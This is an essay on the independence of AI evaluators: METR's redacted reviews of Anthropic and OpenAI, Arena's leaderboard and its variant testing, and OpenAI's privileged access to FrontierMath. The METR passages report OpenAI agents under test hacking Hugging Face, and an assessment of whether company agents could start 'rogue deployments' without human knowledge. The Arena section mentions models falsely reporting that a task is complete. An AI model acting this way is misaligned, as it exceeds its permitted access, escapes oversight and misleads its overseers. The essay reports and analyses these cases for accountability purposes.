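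The first of these documents, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains the unwelcome finding that it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR still agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

METR's access also let it challenge Anthropic's public wording. In August Anthropic published a report judging that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and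 it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outside critics can't catch this kind of reframing, because doing so requires private figures, which METR depends on Anthropic to provide.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the speed of Anthropic's progress more broadly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

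METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes the redactions more serious, because another analyst with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

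Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is believable for estimates of algorithmic progress. There is little sign that Anthropic was hiding a disagreement, since it broadly accepts METR's conclusions. It is also unclear which finding a company would prefer, since fast progress may please investors but alarm regulators.

The assessment shows that a redaction right can be almost as strong as a veto. When an evaluator learns almost everything from private records, a right to redact any non-public information covers most of what it could publish. Anthropic left METR's conclusion in place, but readers couldn't check most of the reasons for it.

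Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not reached a conclusion on this. Rules about publication don't protect against such a change, because there is no finding to suppress. An evaluator can only tell readers that it had planned the check, as METR did.

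### One report on four companies

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of its risk report, but not over a larger METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. For that project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them very hard to stop.

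METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them that they had no right to approve it and that the draft was only for notice. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

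Those terms gave the four companies equal standing with one another but not with METR's critics. A week also left the companies little time to lobby for changes.

The companies also kept a right to redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it concedes that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without notice.

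Each company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the first piece of non-public information for the report. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for this approval, a company could apparently have read METR's findings and then withdrawn. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company withdrew. If one left because its private report was unfavorable, METR's picture of the industry is too positive.

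METR says it offered the silent exit because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

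METR gives its relationships with companies as part of its reason for leaving out weak and irrelevant claims, though any careful editor would cut such claims anyway. Its executive summary mentions no equal restraint with weak claims that flattered a company. If METR cut unflattering claims more readily than flattering ones, the report came out slightly kinder than the evidence, even though METR could defend every cut. The companies didn't have to ask for these cuts, so a reader who had every contract and a full list of redactions would still not find them.

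### OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate at its offices. They spent six days there. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. METR took no payment, apart from the credits already mentioned.

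OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done in those weeks but not assess how well OpenAI had responded. A scope limit like this can keep unwelcome findings out of a report without anyone having to edit it afterwards.

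OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their work, so the work could not be quietly abandoned. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR worked with it to find acceptable wording to describe the redactions. OpenAI removed some figures and allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to OpenAI. METR paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from the agents' own words. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

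OpenAI also gave METR feedback that went beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The edits to emphasis and tone are reframing, and the company under investigation prompted them. A reader would need the earlier wording to judge whether these edits made the report fairer.

OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication, so it could not comment on the emphasis and tone, as OpenAI could with METR's report.

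The exchange of drafts improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. In its first report to the company, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days to answer them. In its second report, METR noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied more comprehensive records. A company that reads such a criticism in a draft can argue for softer wording or fix the problem. OpenAI fixed at least part of it, and METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

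### METR's critics and its defense

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, it was too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators such as METR.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would usually count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably fail a similar test. Gyges acknowledges that METR deserves credit for the disclosure. But friendships can soften a report as easily as fees can, and a policy on funding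 doesn't address them.

The point about authority is more serious. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well, but it is hard to see how it meets the operational part while its staff use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools.

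Three weeks before Gyges wrote, METR had already explained in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that companies may stop inviting outside investigators in after serious incidents if the investigators are too demanding. METR says that it was conscious of this during the investigation and that it affected judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

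METR's argument has some force as long as cooperation is voluntary. If METR had insisted on printing a hundred extracts, OpenAI might have investigated alone, and the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But the same argument can justify any concession less harmful than losing the whole investigation, and it can justify better terms for a company that seems reluctant than for an eager one. It also implies much of what the critics claim, that a company's freedom to refuse the next investigation influences how an evaluator writes up this one.

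But the influence has clear limits. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. The most direct evidence of softening is METR's own admission about weak claims, tone and redactions, which concerns minor details of the reports more than their conclusions.

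### Money and access as rival explanations

The companies paid METR nothing throughout, but their powers over its work varied a great deal. In spring 2026 Anthropic could veto one METR publication but not another. By November it had apparently given up the veto and was redacting heavily. OpenAI could block METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but for the Hugging Face report in August METR describes only redactions and feedback. Fees can't explain these differences. The companies controlled the models and records METR needed, and the terms were negotiated separately each time.

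Evaluators who take fees usually also need access to the developer's next model, so either dependence could explain why they soften a finding. METR softened some of its text without any fee. To attribute such changes to payment, one would have to show that paid evaluators make more concessions than unpaid ones with the same need for access. The little evidence available doesn't clearly show this. SecureBio charges some companies and still forbids them to redact unfavorable findings. METR agreed, without payment, to terms under which Anthropic could have blocked a whole review.

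However, METR's example doesn't prove that fees are harmless, because METR is one organization, with wealthy donors and an unusual willingness to describe its own compromises. An evaluator that also needed a developer's fee to pay its staff might compromise on conclusions where METR compromised on tone. METR's free tokens also make the comparison less clear, though its finances suggest that it could replace many of them.

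Outsiders know about nearly all of these powers because METR disclosed them. One disclosure led Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, to write to Anthropic on November 27, 2026, asking on what basis it had made its redactions to METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The company declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information.

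## Arena, a leaderboard whose customers are the companies it ranks

METR usually reports on one developer at a time, so an overly favorable finding does little direct harm to other developers. On a leaderboard, a company that moves up a place pushes a rival down. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known leaderboard for AI models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model.

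### How blind votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes by people who already know them don't count toward the ranking.

Some models face stronger opponents than others, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead of simply counting wins. This statistical method gives every competitor a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. On a scale like that of chess ratings, a model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

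The top models have very close scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model had a win rate of only 58 percent against the twentieth. That is a score difference of about 56 points, so a few points can move a model several places. Arena now gives every model a unique rank and separately shows the uncertainty as a range of ranks the model might deserve.

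### The Llama 4 episode

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, scored very well on the leaderboard. But the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, optimized for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the public version to the site and promised to update its policies.

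Arena corrected a flattering result for one of the largest companies it ranks, but only after a public scandal. The episode also drew attention to Arena's rules, which allowed companies to test unreleased models on the site under code names, see the scores, and then decide what to release.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice in detail. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. The others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit whose models Arena also ranks.

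The authors disclose that the study began with a grievance in November 2024, when they asked Arena why one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models. During those discussions, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants. Cohere stood to gain if Arena took advantages away from Cohere's larger rivals, which is a reason to trust the paper's counts more than its rhetoric.

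The study covers about two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Its evidence on private testing is more limited, coming from about 5,800 battles that the authors collected from the site between January and March 2025. They identified the makers of anonymous models by asking the models, a method they admit is approximate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, just before the Llama 4 launch. Google had ten, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers happened to be watching during Meta's launch, so they may have undercounted variants from companies that launched at other times. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".

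These companies could keep Arena from publishing the scores of variants they didn't release. This let them test several variants and publish only the best score, as bond issuers do when they collect several ratings.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data companies could collect from Arena. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 percent, mainly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka. Private testing widens the gap because each extra variant also collects prompts.

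Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public list of retired models had only 47 entries. The 205 included 80 percent of the proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of the open ones. A model that no longer appears keeps a score based on old prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1 percent of the total to 15.7 percent in under two years.

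To find out whether the data was useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a rival model from Meta, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the score fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

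The authors also experimented on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, both former candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A company that could choose which of those two results to publish would have gained nine or ten places.

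### Why the best of several tests is too high

A company that tests many variants and keeps the highest-scoring one may find a variant that people really prefer, and may also gain because that variant happened to draw favorable voters.

Luck alone can substantially raise a company's best score. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules. Ignoring ties and assuming opponents of equal strength with known scores, random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation, or typical error, of about 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 17 points too high on average. That is almost a third of the distance between first and twentieth place. With 27 copies, the expected gain is about 22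 points.

More votes reduce the effect. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the median model on the live leaderboard had 3,464 votes at launch. With that many votes, the best of 27 identical copies would score only about 12 points too high. When Messing resampled 4,676 real Arena matches, the best of 27 gained between 32 and 56 points, but scores from so few matches are much noisier than those on the live site.

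Now suppose the ten variants differ, and their true scores also have a standard deviation of 11 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(11² + 11²), or about 15.6 points, and the best will be about 24 points above the average. Half of that lead is real, and the other half is luck that should disappear as new people vote. A company allowed only one test gets neither half, unless it can find its best variant some other way.

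Even the real half of the gain is an improvement only in what Arena measures, which is how much voters like a model's answers. The Llama 4 model that Meta tuned for human preference may well have deserved its score on that measure, but that doesn't make it better at anything else.

Related variants often make the same mistakes, which can reduce the benefit of testing many of them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that on benchmarks with fixed questions, 27 related variants may inflate the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Arena has less of this protection because each variant gets its own prompts and voters. Hays and colleagues compare a clone to an extra lottery ticket, and prove that under Arena's ranking method a company with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first can gain by submitting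 clones, even if every variant's score is public.

### Arena's reply

Arena answered the main charges in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Charge | Arena's reply | Does it answer the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Open models get little of the data | Open models account for 40.9 percent, once open-weight models such as Llama are included | Partly. The study's own figures for all open models add up to 38.6 percent, but 124 models shared it |
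| Private testing can add about 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Yes, as to size |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlap | Yes, as to accuracy, but a company can still publish the luckier score |
| Large labs get special treatment in private testing | Any provider can submit as many variants as Arena has capacity for, and Cohere had tested nine models that year | Partly. Equal permission helps only those who know about it |
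| The policy was unstated | The rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | Partly. Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants |
| Arena data can double a model's win rate | The test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Mostly, though results on that test closely track Arena's rankings |
| Google's and OpenAI's models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | It explains the difference but does not remove the advantage |

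Arena is right about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. The rough calculation above gives about 14 points for Arena's example of 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to Arena's own estimate.

Arena's reply is much weaker on withheld scores. Arena doesn't deny that a company can test many variants and publish only one score. It argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. Both arguments have merit, but a launch gets the most attention in its first days, before many new votes have arrived. New votes also don't help a rival that never had the chance to compare ten variants on real users.

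Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, made a similar complaint about Arena's first response on social media, in which Arena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. Under that rule, a company can't advertise one variant's score while selling another, but it can still release whichever variant scored best. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores.

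### From research project to business

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month the study appeared. In September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI labs, other businesses and developers. The Next Web reports that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) reached $30 million in December and $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena said at the time that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was beginning to take on that role.

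All the evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion* dates from before Arena's paid service. Meta could test 27 variants because it had that many, knew it was allowed to test them, and had a working relationship with Arena. The study therefore shows privilege that came from scale and relationships, but it can't show what developers get by paying Arena.

Payment may give Arena a new reason to keep allowing private tests. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that customers pay based on usage. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that revenue rises with the number of battles and votes a customer runs, and that much of the early revenue came from a few large customers. If private tests count as paid use, Arena would lose revenue by limiting them as Singh and colleagues suggested, for example to three variants at a time. Arena's published rules don't specify whether private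 tests are free.

Customers get a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users, representative samples of the feedback it is based on, and agreed delivery dates. Arena promises to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of its own commercial interests. It offers flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

Nobody appears to have measured whether paying customers rank higher than they should. Hays and colleagues, and Yang and Chen, study the effect of submitting or hiding variants, not of payment. A proper test would require knowing who paid and when, and Arena did not name its customers when it launched the service. It would also require a separate measure of the same models' quality, because the companies that can afford Arena's service probably make better models anyway. In October 2026 several OpenAI models led Arena's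 new alignment ranking, which measures failures such as falsely reporting that a task is complete, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. One can't infer anything about bias from these positions without knowing what either company pays.

### The current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out very different rules for released and unreleased models.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. If it doesn't, Arena runs the test until the score is stable, gives the company the result privately and takes the model off the site. Companies can test as many variants as Arena's system can handle. The rules don't require anyone to publish the number of variants tested or the scores of any that a company decides not to release.

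This in effect lets developers withdraw any unreleased model without public notice, which favors companies that keep their models private until launch. A university group that puts its weights online first gives up the right to withdraw, and it probably never had ten variants to choose from.

Arena has fixed some of the problems that critics raised. A company that makes a model available early must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. This rule directly addresses what happened with Llama 4. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, and normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments.

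In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The policy it introduced in September 2025 is better in that it covers any model a company tested anonymously before release. But the "preliminary" label now lasts until there are "enough" new votes, without a specified number, and it doesn't show how many variants the company tested.

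Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they had and whether they had finalized the list before seeing any results. The second question matters because a company can use feedback from its first batch to build the next. Hays and colleagues instead suggest having each company rank its own models. If the votes contradicted that order, the models affected would all get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky clone would gain its owner almost nothing. This would work against public clones, but a company could still choose its best variant in private tests before submitting anything.

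Arena has become harder to check in one respect. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a 2025 version of the rules, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard starting in July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. It now releases "a fraction" of its data. It still says anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it publishes, but an auditor with only some of the votes can't reproduce the exact scores.

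### Who can contest a score

Arena's rules contain no procedure for disputing a score. In them, Arena invites feedback from everyone, paying or not, by email or on the code-sharing site GitHub. As written, the rules give customers no more right to a correction than anyone else.

In practice, customers have better evidence for contesting a score. To show that voters or Arena's software treated its model unfairly, a company needs to see the battles the model lost. Paying customers get representative samples of the feedback, and companies testing unreleased models get conversation data. Others must rely on the data Arena releases to everyone, which may not include those battles. Customers also have a commercial contact at Arena and deadlines it has agreed to meet. Non-customers therefore can't contest a score on equal terms, though this doesn't prove that Arena has ever changed a score because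 a customer asked.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is the best public record of corrections. In August 2026, Arena replaced two image models' scores, which came from servers run by the hosting company fal.ai, with results from the models' native servers. In June it removed muse-spark from its coding leaderboard without giving a reason. Entries include what changed and when, but usually not who requested the change.

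Some changes to Arena's scoring method also help particular kinds of model. Its "steerability" score used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge. In an explanation addressed to "the community and our customers", it said that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. The new method is clearly better, but it also favors the newest models from the leading labs, who are the most likely buyers of Arena's service.

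Not every change goes that way. In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies, and adjusted the scores to remove this. The advantage would mostly have gone to companies whose models people already choose to chat with, so the correction probably lowered the most popular labs' scores.

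A critic who thinks a company's score is too high is in the weakest position to challenge it. They can email Arena, as the company can, but they can't find out how many other variants the company tried first.

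## FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark commissioned by OpenAI

Unlike Arena, whose scores come from visitors' preferences, most benchmarks have an answer key. A developer who can read the key can look for mistakes that lower its models' scores. OpenAI has this advantage on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath and uses it to compare OpenAI's models with those of other developers.

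FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. To answer, a model submits a short program that returns the solution, often a whole number, and Epoch's software checks it. Each problem is worth one point, with no credit for reasoning. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly scores zero.

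### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. Epoch added a mention of OpenAI's funding to its paper the same day. OpenAI had run the test itself, and according to Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch took no part in it.

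In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* set off a public argument, and mathematicians who had written problems complained that they had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the main terms:

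- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can read the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as a holdout.
- Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

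These terms did not let OpenAI block an unfavorable score, unlike its contracts with safety testers, which gave it approval rights. They did let OpenAI keep its involvement secret. Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement, so for six weeks readers could not know that a developer had paid for the test.

The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch acknowledges that many of the mathematicians didn't know an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it could have told them. When it named OpenAI in December, it still did not explain who owned the problems or who could read the answers.

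Most critics worried that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. People at OpenAI denied this, and Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Outsiders couldn't test the denial because Epoch had not yet finished the holdout set.

### What OpenAI can see and its rivals can't

OpenAI later paid for a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, and the original set became Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes OpenAI's access to the unpublished problems as of early 2026.

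| Set | Unpublished problems | Problems OpenAI can read | Solutions OpenAI can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

When an OpenAI model fails a problem, OpenAI's staff can run the problem a hundred times. If the model keeps returning the same "wrong" answer, they can check the official solution for mistakes and send Epoch a proof of any they find. Google or Anthropic would see only a percentage score. Their servers may process the questions while Epoch tests their models, but they don't get the official answers, and Epoch can't share them without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI would have this advantage even if it never trained on the problems.

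A corrected answer on a shared benchmark helps every model that solved the problem, but OpenAI could still gain on its rivals because it has most reason to check the problems its own models were marked as failing. Suppose two equally good models each solve ten problems in Tiers 1–3 whose official answers are wrong, and the two sets of ten don't overlap. If only the first model's developer can find the errors, that model gains ten points out of 290 and the other gains none. The first model then leads by 3.4 percentage points, even if every correction is accurate and Epoch rescores both models impartially.

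OpenAI can also run the benchmark privately as often as it likes and choose which results to announce, much as developers could with unreleased models on Arena. It has sometimes shared such runs with Epoch. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts how many problems any model had ever solved, and the count includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI carried out and Epoch graded.

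### Whether OpenAI used the answer key to get corrections

Epoch's changelogs for FrontierMath don't mention any request from OpenAI, but they also give little information about who noticed an error first.

The revision that most clearly favored OpenAI came in January 2026, when Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems. Epoch's software had graded one of them incorrectly, so Epoch regraded stored answers from earlier runs. Only GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, all from OpenAI, had answered it correctly. The other problem was badly stated. Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10 percent on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. One of them, GPT-5.2 Pro, got credit for both problems, which were worth about 4 percentage points together.

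Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found both faults itself while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. That model had just scored 31 percent, against a previous record of 19 percent, so it was more likely than most to have solved a problem that other models failed. The rescoring also seems fair, because models below the 10 percent cutoff, which weren't given a chance to try the corrected problem, would probably have failed it anyway. But Epoch found these errors because it was looking closely at an OpenAI model, and equal attention to a Google model might have turned up different ones.

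Epoch later made a far larger revision. It had originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent. On May 11, 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published on June 12, reports errors in 42 percent after people checked the flags. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

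This is the best available evidence that OpenAI made little use of its answer key to get corrections. OpenAI had been able to read most of the solutions for about a year and a half. If its staff had been checking them systematically and reporting what they found, Epoch would probably have known about many more errors by October 2025. However, OpenAI may have noticed errors and allowed for them without telling Epoch. Many of the errors may also have been too hard to find until AI models became good enough to check the mathematics.

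It is less clear which developers gained from the June revision. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities and that Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first. So the benchmark's sponsor, OpenAI, was not in first place after the biggest correction in the benchmark's history. But the changelog doesn't include each model's score before and after the revision, or a list of the older models that Epoch retested. OpenAI's models could have gained more than others and still finished behind Fable 5.

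Epoch could check much of this with data it should already have. If OpenAI had been getting errors fixed in the problems whose solutions it could read, the 2026 review should have found fewer errors in those problems than in comparable held-out ones. The changelog breaks the errors down only by tier, so it doesn't show this comparison.

Scores on the held-out problems provide a weaker check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI could read and 42 percent of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 scores were similar, at 18 and 50 percent. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, and the Tier 4 results are the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the answers.

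These comparisons can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so an advantage of 3 or 4 points from well-chosen corrections would not be detectable.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised in its January 2025 statement to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This notice was still on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in mid-November 2026, when the changelog listed no revisions since June.

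The holdout is also stronger in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI can't read even the questions for 20 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems. In Tiers 1–3 it can read every question, and a good mathematician or model can sometimes work out the missing solution.

Epoch has also taken money from another developer on better terms. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment and the credits, signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept full editorial control. It then published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent for Grok 4.

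Epoch AI's evaluation of Grok 4 is only one case, but it gives little sign of favoritism toward xAI, the customer. Epoch adopted a limit on the length of the model's output that xAI had recommended. But network and server errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted these as failures because it was short of time. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it retried failed problems at least ten times before marking them wrong. Grok 4 scored poorly, and *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* also criticized xAI for grading its own model on a mathematics competition without much transparency.

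Two newer benchmarks depend less on a secret answer key. One of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved, and Epoch AI checks proposed solutions with programs called verifiers. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath* page for the benchmark, developers can pay for access to the verifiers, and Epoch commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. Developers who pay still have a better chance of finding a faulty verifier than those who don't.

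Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Fifty of the problem statements come from a collection run by Google, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch warns that the statements may contain errors. Because a computer can check any proof, no company needs a private copy of the solutions to know whether its model succeeded.

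### SWE-bench Verified and who gets a hearing

OpenAI did publish an audit of SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the creators of the original SWE-bench and had software developers screen out unclear tasks and unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other AI developers to do the same.

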